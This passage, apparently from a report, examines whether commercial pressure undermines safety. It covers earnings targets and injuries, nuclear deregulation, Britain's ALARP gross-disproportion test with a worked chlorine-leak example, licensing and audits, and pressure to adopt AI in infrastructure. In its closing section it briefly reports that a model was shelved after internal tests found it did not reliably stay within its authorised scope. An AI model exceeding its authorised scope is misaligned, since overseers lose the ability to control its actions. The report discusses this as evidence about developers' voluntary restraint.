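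Madsen's pattern also appears outside aviation. Missing stock-market analysts' earnings forecasts can hurt a company's share price. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that met or just beat these forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group's injury rate was about 12 percent higher, they report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured in that group, compared with one in 27 at the other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. In a workforce of 10,000, the difference is about 46 injuries.

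Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. This fits Rasmussen's account well. But a rush of orders could also raise both earnings and injuries without any manager trying to meet the forecast, so pressure may not explain the whole link.

Outside attention can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal governance was weak. Analysts' forecasts give companies targets to meet, but the same analysts may also discourage companies from endangering workers to meet them.

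### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

Starting in the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies whose prices regulators no longer set. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, tested this with records from 103 reactors. She used a *difference-in-differences* method, which subtracts the change at reactors that were not sold from the change at those that were. This removes the effect of industry-wide improvements, such as better equipment. For example, if shutdowns fell by 30 percent at the sold reactors and 20 percent at the others, only the extra 10 percentage points would count as an effect of the sale.

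| Measure | Change after the sale | Change for the same amount of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

None of the figures in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so they don't prove an improvement, but they make a large decline in safety unlikely. For shutdowns and enforcement actions, the data rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent. The right-hand column adjusts for the reactors running more of the time after the sale, which gave them more chances to go wrong. The falls in shutdowns and enforcement actions are significant in that column. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell, but the estimates are imprecise. The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014), also concludes that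 safety improved.

Enforcement actions had been rising at the reactors before utilities sold them, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor loses a lot of money. Fuel and other running costs came to about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at nuclear plants and 4.1 cents at fossil-fuel steam plants. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price at its own cost, a 1,000 MW reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs, and an unplanned shutdown stops that income. Under the old rules, a utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, so the new owners had a stronger reason to do the maintenance that prevents breakdowns. Much of that maintenance also makes a reactor safer.

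### When pressure does harm

The reactor result shows that the profit motive can support safety when an unsafe event quickly costs the owner money. It is less reassuring about failures that leave the plant running. Hausman mentions spent fuel storage and on-site security, where neglect might not interrupt sales. An owner about to close a reactor might also skip repairs, because there is little future income to protect.

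The chlorine fault at the water works is a failure of this kind. The pumps keep running, customers keep paying, and the owner may hear about the problem only when people fall ill. A seized pump, by contrast, would interrupt the service and bring a repair bill. An owner under commercial pressure might therefore maintain the pumps well but neglect the sampling.

A shortage of cash can make operations less safe even when the incentives are good, because an owner may be unable to fund maintenance that they know would pay for itself. That could explain Rose's finding about smaller airlines. A quarterly financial target within reach creates a different problem, because it gives managers a reason to make any saving that shows up before the quarter ends, and spending on extra staff, training and spare parts is easy to postpone for three months.

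Strong regulation can limit all of these effects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at the plants and can order an unsafe reactor to shut down, so owners can lose income over a danger that might otherwise stay hidden. A plant whose regulator rarely visits doesn't face this financial risk, so Hausman's result may not apply to a small water works.

The studies mostly count fairly frequent events, such as injuries and unplanned shutdowns, which may not reflect the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman could not observe that risk directly, and a plant could have fewer shutdowns while a rarely used backup deteriorates. Some shutdowns also happen because a protection system worked as intended. An owner who wanted to avoid lost output might set the trip limits too loosely, which would reduce the number of shutdowns but increase the danger. Fires and enforcement actions also fell at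 the reactors, which makes that explanation less likely there.

### Pressure to adopt AI

Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, believes the rush to adopt AI is already affecting infrastructure. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he writes that chief executives, boards and investors are pushing infrastructure owners to adopt it. He thinks companies would be slower to buy the same products if they were not called AI. He says this haste puts pressure on testing time and leads to too much confidence in new suppliers and poor communication between the staff who manage risk and those who manage adoption.

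He also describes serious discussions and some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms. Shorter tests would matter most for this kind of closed-loop control.

Lee deals with many industrial customers, so he is well placed to notice such a trend. But he gives no figures for how long tests used to take or take now, and he names no owner that shortened them. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Dragos, sells OT monitoring software and the article recommends it by name. Lee (2026) repeated the claim in September in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, but the data in that article are about how quickly companies contain ransomware. Some of his advice, such as keeping the ability to run a plant without AI, would earn Dragos little and is sensible whether or not he is right about testing.

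Survey evidence confirms that energy companies are interested in AI, but not that they are rushing to adopt it. In October 2025, 96 percent of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewable energy called AI a strategic focus, while 42 percent said their companies were still exploring it or at an early stage, according to POWER. The gap could mean that pressure is building on cautious engineers, or that their caution is preventing hasty adoption. The article does not name the organisation that ran the survey, and its author works for Actalent, a services company. It also cites a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 38 percent of power company executives called a shortage of skilled labour a core challenge. A company short of skilled people would find it harder to test a new system thoroughly, even without a deadline.

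Neither survey, as POWER describes them, covers testing times or accidents, and Lee's articles contain no measurements of either. The studies of airlines, reactors and workplace injuries use data from before the current wave of AI. None of this evidence therefore measures how much the pressure to adopt AI affects safety in infrastructure. The older studies do give reasons for concern. Testing is easy to shorten, a launch date is a target within reach, and a bad recommendation may cost the owner nothing for months. On the other hand, the owner of a profitable power station would soon notice if a model kept tripping it.

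A useful study would record how many weeks engineers planned to test each system, how many they got, and whether a board or investor had set the launch date. It would then count smaller events after launch, such as switches to the fallback and wrong doses found by hand sampling, because serious accidents would be too rare to help. If each of sixty water works poisoned or infected its customers once in 500 years, the whole group would have about one case every eight years.

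They would also have to compare each owner's rushed projects with its unhurried ones, because owners who rush may differ in other ways. New York's twice-yearly reports from utilities could provide some of the data if the state also asked for planned and actual test dates.

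## Should safety override commercial considerations, and what would make it do so?

Three rules for deciding how much an owner ought to spend on safety can give different answers about the same piece of equipment. The nuclear industry's official formula makes safety an overriding priority. British law requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under plain cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth buying only if its benefits at least cover its cost. Even a good study of rushed projects would not settle how much the owner ought to spend.

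### One purchase, three answers

Suppose the invented water works stores its chlorine as a pressurised gas, and a large leak would kill ten people nearby. A protection channel detects leaks and closes the valves. With that channel alone, the chance of a fatal leak is 1 in 1,000 per year. A second channel would cost £2 million and lower the chance to 1 in 10,000 for 20 years. The expected number of lives saved is

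10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) × 20 = 0.18

To compare this with the cost, analysts need a value for preventing one death. This value reflects what people will pay for many small reductions in risk that together prevent one death, not the price of any particular person's life. At an assumed £2 million per death prevented, the second channel's benefit is £0.36 million, and its cost is 5.6 times that. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a lower value of £1,336,800, in 2003 prices, in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. At that value, the cost is 8.3 times the benefit.

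The table adds a third channel at the same price, on the generous assumption that it would cut the remaining risk tenfold again.

| Purchase | Expected lives saved | Cost divided by benefit | If benefits must cover the cost | If the cost may reach ten times the benefit | If safety always comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel | 0.18 | 5.6 | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| Third channel | 0.018 | 56 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |

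### Safety as an overriding priority

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote *Safety Culture* (1991) after the Chernobyl accident. The report defines a safety culture as the attitudes and characteristics that ensure, "as an overriding priority", that safety issues receive the attention "warranted by their significance". This is milder than "safety first", because safety issues must get attention before other concerns, but an owner doesn't have to buy every possible safeguard.

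Giving safety priority is most useful when someone has to decide quickly. An operator who smells chlorine may have to close the valves before knowing whether the leak is real, and may wait too long if they expect to have to justify the lost output. A firm rule also counters the gradual drift towards the limit of safe operation that Rasmussen described, because managers can't approve one small cut to safety after another.

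Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers make a similar case for caution in regulation. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) calls caution a foundational principle of nuclear law, because a regulatory failure could be catastrophic.

If safety always overrode cost in equipment purchases, the owner would have to buy the third channel, then a fourth, and so on without limit. That money might save more lives if spent on hand sampling or a second chlorine sensor. The priority makes better sense as a rule for operation, meaning that no deadline or sales target justifies running outside the safe limits. The owner then needs another rule for deciding where those limits should be and what equipment should enforce them.

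### Cost grossly out of proportion to the risk

Britain's safety standard, usually called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The law required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of underground travelling roads unless this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes him as saying that an owner could leave out a precaution only after showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

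The burden of proof lay on the owner, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains. If engineers want a second channel, the owner has to prove that it isn't worthwhile. This matters because the owner usually knows most about the plant and has most to gain from a low estimate of the risk.

Asquith gave no figure for "gross". HSE's checklist says that the factor can be anything above 1, rises with the risk and is unlikely to exceed 10. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, reports that in nuclear practice the factor is 10 for a new installation whose risk is at the regulator's upper benchmark, and 1 at the lower benchmark, where inspectors stop pressing for improvements.

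HSE treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. If the ten people near the chlorine store are always there, each faces a risk a thousand times higher. That would justify a factor near 10, and the owner would probably have to buy the second channel. HSE also doesn't allow cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, so it might not accept the calculation.

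A high factor doesn't always require heavy spending. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of this happening is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Preventing the explosion entirely has an expected benefit of about £9,300, so even with a factor of 10 the company would have to spend only about £93,000.

### What goes into the calculation

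The result depends heavily on which savings the owner counts. Under HSE's rules, the owner must subtract any savings from the cost, including damage to the plant that the measure would prevent. If a leak at the water works would also cause £50 million of damage, the second channel prevents an expected £0.9 million of it. The net cost falls to £1.1 million, about three times the benefit. If the damage would exceed about £91 million, the channel passes even a one-to-one test.

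HSE's discount rates also favour safety. Owners may discount future health benefits by at most 1.5 percent a year, but must discount future costs by at least 3.5 percent. Discounting reduces the value of the lives saved at the water works from £0.36 million to £0.31 million. If the whole £2 million is due at the start, the cost rises to 6.5 times the benefit. If half is maintenance spread evenly over the 20 years, discounting lowers the cost too, and the ratio is about 5.5. HSE uses the same two rates in *Annex 1*, its analysis of changes to accident-reporting rules.

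The estimate of the risk matters more than either adjustment. Suppose half of the first channel's failures would also disable the second, for example because both detectors are in the same pit and it floods. The second channel would then cut the chance of a fatal leak only to about 1 in 2,000. It would save 0.1 lives and cost ten times its benefit, which is at the limit. An owner could use that figure to argue against buying the channel, but it would be better to move one detector.

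HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose an owner can reject a measure only if it costs more than 10 times its benefit. An estimated ratio of 20 isn't a convincing case for rejection, because the ratio would fall below 7 if the true risk were three times the estimate. The owner can meet this objection by showing that the risk estimate was already pessimistic.

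Cost-benefit analysis also can't excuse what HSE calls "evidently poor engineering", or a failure to follow relevant good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If separate sensors for control and alarms are established practice, the owner of the water works could not use a cost-benefit calculation to defend the low-chlorine alarm that shared a sensor with the model. This matters because a small chance of harm is easy to underestimate in such a calculation.

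### The dispute over the word "gross"

Courts have not applied the test consistently. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reads the decision as requiring some disproportion between the risk and the cost, but not a gross one. HSE's guidance for major hazard sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, still requires "gross" disproportion. According to the Taskforce, lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's comment is binding.

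The Taskforce wants new legislation to settle the matter with a test of whether a measure is proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk, the cost and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, acknowledges that the firm had proposed a nearly identical test. He notes that the change would affect health and safety law well beyond nuclear power.

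This could determine whether the second channel is bought. A cost of 5.6 times the benefit is disproportionate in the ordinary sense, but not grossly so by HSE's standard. The proposed list of factors doesn't include weights, so two reasonable inspectors could disagree about the purchase.

The UK government's response was narrower than the recommendation. In March 2026, it promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, after a consultation on keeping people equally well protected. It planned to finish by the end of the year. Across the wider programme, departments had made significant headway on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations by late September, and some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late, according to an analysis described in Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering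 nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026).

A published factor would be better than a vague term such as "gross" or "proportionate". Owners could then work out in advance what they had to buy, and the public could see how strongly the rule favoured safety.

### The case for a one-to-one test

The best argument for plain cost-benefit analysis is that it saves more lives for the same money. The second channel costs £11 million for each expected life saved. If a safer road junction saves a life for every £2 million, the same money would save five or six times as many lives there. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends consistent values for this reason. According to the guidance, these would increase spending in some areas and reduce it where benefits don't justify the cost.

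That argument works well for a government department with one budget for roads, flood defences and hospitals, but less well for the owner of a water works. If the owner doesn't buy the second channel, the £2 million will probably go to shareholders or lower bills, not to a road junction. The ten people near the store would still face the risk, and most of them would gain little from the saving.

A one-to-one test also treats overestimates and underestimates of the risk alike, although the owner has a financial reason to prefer an underestimate. A factor above 1 partly corrects for this, but it can't correct for an accident that nobody included in the analysis, so good practice has to remain a minimum requirement.

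The Taskforce's more modest case for cost-benefit analysis is convincing. Nuclear companies often calculate how much a measure reduces risk, but they rarely compare that reduction with the measure's cost. Most of their arguments about practicability are qualitative, so owners can call cheap measures impractical and inspectors can call expensive ones necessary. Calculating the ratio of cost to benefit would be useful even under a rule that allows it to reach ten.

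### When caution does harm

The Taskforce argues that British nuclear regulators keep demanding lower risks for little benefit. Its clearest example is the lower benchmark for radiation beyond a site's boundary. Regulators started from an acceptable risk of death of one in a million per year. The standard model of radiation risk assumes a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so they divided one in a million by 5 percent to get a benchmark of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures.

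In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose benchmarks because the industry's typical doses had fallen, not because radiation looked more dangerous. Companies that had kept doses lower than required thus raised the standard for everyone. The Taskforce also describes a reactor design that gained expensive air filters to reduce emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert, the filters removed a yearly risk of about 1 in 200 million for the most exposed person. During the same review, one of an inspector's alternatives for handling spent fuel was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure, but the regulator eventually accepted the original design.

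These examples show that excessive caution happens but not how common it is. Ministers had asked the Taskforce to find ways of speeding up nuclear projects, and it didn't count the cases in which an inspector's challenge exposed a real danger. The Taskforce treats over-strict targets as one of several causes of high costs, whereas the Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* blames ALARP for much of the industry's decline. It rightly points out that regulators have an incentive to be cautious, because they take the blame for an accident but don't pay for a delay. But its comparison with cheaper reactors in France and Finland can't separate the effect of the rule from differences in suppliers, workforce and planning law.

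The United States is considering a more drastic change. In July 2026 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep its dose limits but drop the duty to keep exposure below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation safety practice* (2026). Owners would instead take specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. Supporters call the present duty a moving target. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases. A rule with only a limit is clear, but it gives owners no reason to make cheap improvements once they comply. If the limit for the chlorine store were 1 in 1,000, the owner could refuse a second channel even if it cost only £20,000.

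Caution can also kill people. Japan shut its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that campaigns to save electricity after the shutdown also increased deaths on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

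Both studies are good evidence that losing cheap electricity can be deadly. They don't show that Japan should have kept every reactor running, because the shutdown also removed some risk of another accident. The government could also have helped households with their bills and advised vulnerable people to keep cooling their homes.

RAND made a similar argument about new technology in 2017. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, waiting led to more deaths. The argument holds only if the first cars really are safer and an early accident doesn't turn the public against them.

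Experience since then supports both the argument and those conditions. Studies of Waymo's cars, several by the company's own staff, have found that they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in 2023 a car from its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis. Crash rates per mile also leave out some harms, such as cars blocking a street during a power cut. Nobody has published a comparable record for learned models in control rooms, so an owner can't yet claim that delaying their use leads to deaths.

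A safety device can itself cause harm by interrupting an essential service. Suppose the second chlorine channel closes the valves by mistake once a year for 20 years, and each closure interrupts the town's water supply. If more than about 1 in 110 of these interruptions led to a death, perhaps because firefighters had no water, the channel would cause more deaths than it prevented. The owner could prevent these interruptions by keeping a stock of liquid chlorine solution to continue treatment while the gas is off, but a calculation that counted only leaks would not show the need for it.

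For equipment that protects the public, the best of the three rules is the one that lets costs reach several times the benefit, provided the calculation includes the harm from lost service. Governments can reasonably use a one-to-one test when they choose between public programmes. Operators need the rule that gives safety overriding priority, because they can't calculate costs and benefits during an emergency.

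### Licensing and its independence

These rules have little effect if the owner can ignore them. Licensing is the most powerful way to enforce them, because the owner needs permission before it can earn anything. According to the Taskforce, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) will consider shutting down or restricting a facility whose risk exceeds the upper benchmark.

How well a licence protects the public depends on the regulator that issues it. The UK government plans to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a legal objective to further growth, climate and national security goals, and wants it to consider them when it makes decisions. 39 Essex Chambers warns that this may conflict with the purpose of an independent regulator, which is to keep political and economic pressure out of safety decisions. The ONR's head, Mike Finnerty, says it can be more agile while remaining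 "unwavering on safety", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

Weighing the benefits of nuclear power is legitimate, but the timing matters. Ministers could do this once, in public, when they set the level of acceptable risk. HSE's own guidance, which the Taskforce quotes, assigns such matters to the government, not HSE. If an inspector has to weigh economic growth when deciding what to do about a particular faulty valve, commercial pressure is influencing the safety decision.

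### Safety staff, reports, lawsuits and audits

Companies can also give some of their own staff the authority to object. The Taskforce recommends that the engineers responsible for the plant do most of the technical review. A separate team checks that the engineers followed the process and examines the most dangerous areas, and an independent group checks how the company manages risk. The regulator stays outside all three. In Britain's defence nuclear sector, this arrangement has turned into repeated reviews of the same technical detail, which add cost but little safety.

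The survey of Boeing's authorised representatives suggests that internal reviewers also need protection from the managers whose projects they delay. A safety chief would be harder to overrule if they could stop work, reported to the board and earned no bonus for meeting the schedule.

Protected reporting helps when someone lower in an organization knows about a danger that managers don't want to discuss. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally can't use those reports to punish them. These reports reveal information that an inspector would rarely find. But a report helps only if someone with the power to act takes it up, which didn't happen with the engineers' questions about MCAS.

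Liability makes an owner pay for harm after it happens. Suppose the owner of the water works had to pay £2 million for each death. A leak would then cost the owner £20 million, and the second channel would reduce expected payments by £0.36 million over 20 years. That equals the benefit in the one-to-one test, so an owner who considered only money would still refuse to spend £2 million on the channel. If the company had only £5 million to pay with, the expected saving would fall to £90,000. Insurance can cover the shortfall, but it would give the owner a reason to buy a second channel only if the insurer inspected the plant and charged more for a single channel.

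Liability is even weaker when harm is hard to trace. The cause of deaths in a gas leak is obvious, but a stomach infection from under-chlorinated water could be mistaken for food poisoning. Logs of the model's inputs and outputs would help claimants, so an owner that faces only liability has a reason not to keep them. A licence could require the owner to keep these logs.

An outside audit can find such gaps before anyone is hurt, but auditors may be lenient with the companies that choose and pay them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. An infrastructure regulator could copy this arrangement. An auditor of the water works would need to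 test the fallback and compare the chlorine sensor's readings with samples taken by hand, because the documents could be complete even if the plant didn't work.

### What AI developers did without being forced

Several events in 2026 tested whether AI developers would voluntarily restrain themselves. These companies build models and don't run infrastructure, so their conduct is only indirect evidence of how the owners of grids or water works would behave. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can therefore put safety ahead of a launch without a legal order, but it can also reverse that decision later.

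Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a safety promise. In February, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one careful company may let a less careful one take its place. But it also means that the company is no longer committed to pausing when competition is strongest.

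Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which gives the state a firmer basis for checking them than the companies' goodwill.

Most infrastructure owners can't cite competition as a reason to cut testing short. A water company usually has a local monopoly, so no rival will take its customers while it tests a model for another three months. Its customers also can't switch to a more careful supplier, so they depend on the regulator to set a minimum safety standard.
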